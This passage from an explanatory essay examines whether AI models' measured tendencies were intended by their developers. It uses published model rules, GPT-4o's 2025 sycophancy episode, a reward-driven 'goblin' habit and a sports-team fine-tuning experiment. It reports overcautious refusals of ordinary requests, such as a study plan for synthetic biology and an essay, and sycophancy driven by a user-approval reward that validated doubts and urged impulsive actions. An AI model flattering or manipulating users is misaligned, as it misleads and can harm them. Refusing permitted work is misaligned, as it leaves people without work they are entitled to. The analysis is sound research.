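The three judge models often applied the same rules differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the most divisive scenarios instead of 9.7%.

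### Sorting tendencies by the published rules

Despite these ambiguities, published rules can help a researcher judge intent. One way to use them is to sort each measured tendency into one of four groups:

1. Describe the tendency as a behaviour that a rule could cover. "Leans left" is too vague, but "recommends a higher minimum wage when asked for a policy" is specific enough.
2. Find the version of the rules that applied when the model was in training. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for the present or up to three months ahead, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record changes in August 2026 to how models should handle false premises, among other things.
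3. Check whether users can override the rule. Objectivity is a default in the Model Spec, and an explicit instruction can change it. In the stress test, a user demanded one-sided reasons to vote for a presidential candidate and GPT-4.1 chose Joe Biden. The user had arguably permitted the one-sidedness, but hadn't chosen the candidate.
4. Have several people sort the tendency without knowing which developer's models show it, and set aside the cases on which they disagree.
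5. Check whether models from developers without the rule behave the same way.

| Result | What it suggests | What could make this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The developer probably intended it | Other developers' models do it without any such rule |
| Permitted | The developer accepts it, but may not have aimed for it | An internal policy is narrower than the public one |
| Unaddressed | It is more likely to be a by-product | An unpublished policy covers it |
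| Forbidden | The developer probably didn't intend it | The rule is newer than the model, or the developer doesn't enforce it |

The fourth step will remove some interesting cases. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the Model Spec tells models to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Another reader could argue that the rules on factual accuracy require the refusal.

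This sorting will probably work better for failings than for political leanings, because companies write rules against flattery but are unlikely to publish a target for their models' views on economic inequality. That may be one reason Bosnjakovic found a consistent order of developers on failings but not on leanings, though three scales for leanings were too few to show much.

In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model must provide the plan, and it violates the spec if it dwells on whether the business is ethical. If OpenAI's models write such plans without moral remarks more often than other developers' models do, OpenAI probably intended the difference. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the difference appeared only after OpenAI added the example.

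Among the stress-tested models, o3 was the most likely to refuse without elaborating, while Claude models usually explained their concerns and offered alternatives. OpenAI's models generally gave more flat refusals to requests involving chemical risks than to requests on other topics. The self-defence case suggests that the Model Spec allows both styles. OpenAI may have wanted short refusals on dangerous subjects, or its training examples may just have contained many of them. We can't tell from the published rules which explanation is right.

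A deliberate measure can also have unintended effects. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusal to a filter that Anthropic had added against biological weapons. Anthropic probably didn't intend the filter to block an ordinary student's request.

### A forbidden tendency: GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the problem, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours.

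OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account describes several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

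The rule and the quick reversal are good evidence that OpenAI didn't want this behaviour. But the company chose to reward user approval, and it had some warning. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The behaviour was probably an unforeseen result of a deliberate choice.

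Outsiders could have detected GPT-4o's tendency to flatter by asking it the same questions before and after the update, and could have inferred from the Model Spec that the tendency was unplanned. They might also have suspected that user ratings caused it, since rewarding approval is an obvious way to produce flattery. But they couldn't have confirmed this without access to the reward signals, and OpenAI admits that its release notes didn't describe the changes in enough detail.

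### An unaddressed tendency: goblins

General rules on style don't settle how often a model should mention goblins, so the habit in OpenAI's models initially belonged in the unaddressed group. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to its reward for the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, when it noticed that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it:

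$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

The Nerdy personality's system prompt called for playful language, which could explain some of this difference. But when OpenAI compared the reward scores of different responses to the same task, those that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions increased with the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

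Outsiders worked out part of this. On 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, Willison (2026) quoted the instruction OpenAI had added to Codex, its coding product, to forbid the habit. *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reproduces a post by Ethan Mollick, who guessed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

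While the Nerdy personality was available, outsiders could also have compared how often the model used the word "goblin" with and without it. That would have connected the habit to the personality, but not to the reward. They could not make this comparison with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had retired the personality before launch. The model still used the word more than GPT-5.4 did. The rest of the explanation depended on internal training records.

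Both accounts come from the company whose conduct is in question, and a company has a reason to describe an embarrassing tendency as an accident. The goblin account is easier to believe because it includes specific measurements and OpenAI had little to gain from the behavior. An equally detailed account of a political slant would deserve more suspicion and call for an outside audit of the rewards and data.

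### Political answers after training on sports teams

A company might not find the source of a political tendency even by searching its training data for political content. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B assistant on answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states, and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative.

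Each model then answered nine questions, chosen in advance, rating from 0 to 9 its support for policies and parties and how serious a problem climate change is. The original assistant put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of them. Both fine-tuned copies spread their answers more widely and sometimes moved far from the original, but they usually moved together. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, a conservative position in the United States, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original had given 5.

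Without the Southern copy, a researcher could have attributed that 0 to the liberal politics of the coasts. The two copies' similar answers suggest that the cause was something their training had in common. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to state opinions, which the original usually denied having. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes defended the rating and sometimes replied that it should have been a 9.

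The experiment shows that training without political content can change a model's political answers, and in a direction the developer wouldn't predict. It's weaker evidence that such training produces stable views, because some of the new answers may be noise and Terry reports only one training run for each dataset. Earlier experiments that Terry cites found more coherent effects, such as a model that was trained to give 19th-century bird names and began to act in other ways as if it were living then.

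A useful control would be a third copy trained on the same number of examples about favourite colours. If its political answers changed in the same way, the cause would be practice at stating preferences, which is common in the data companies use to give their assistants a personality. If they didn't, the cause would be something about sports teams.
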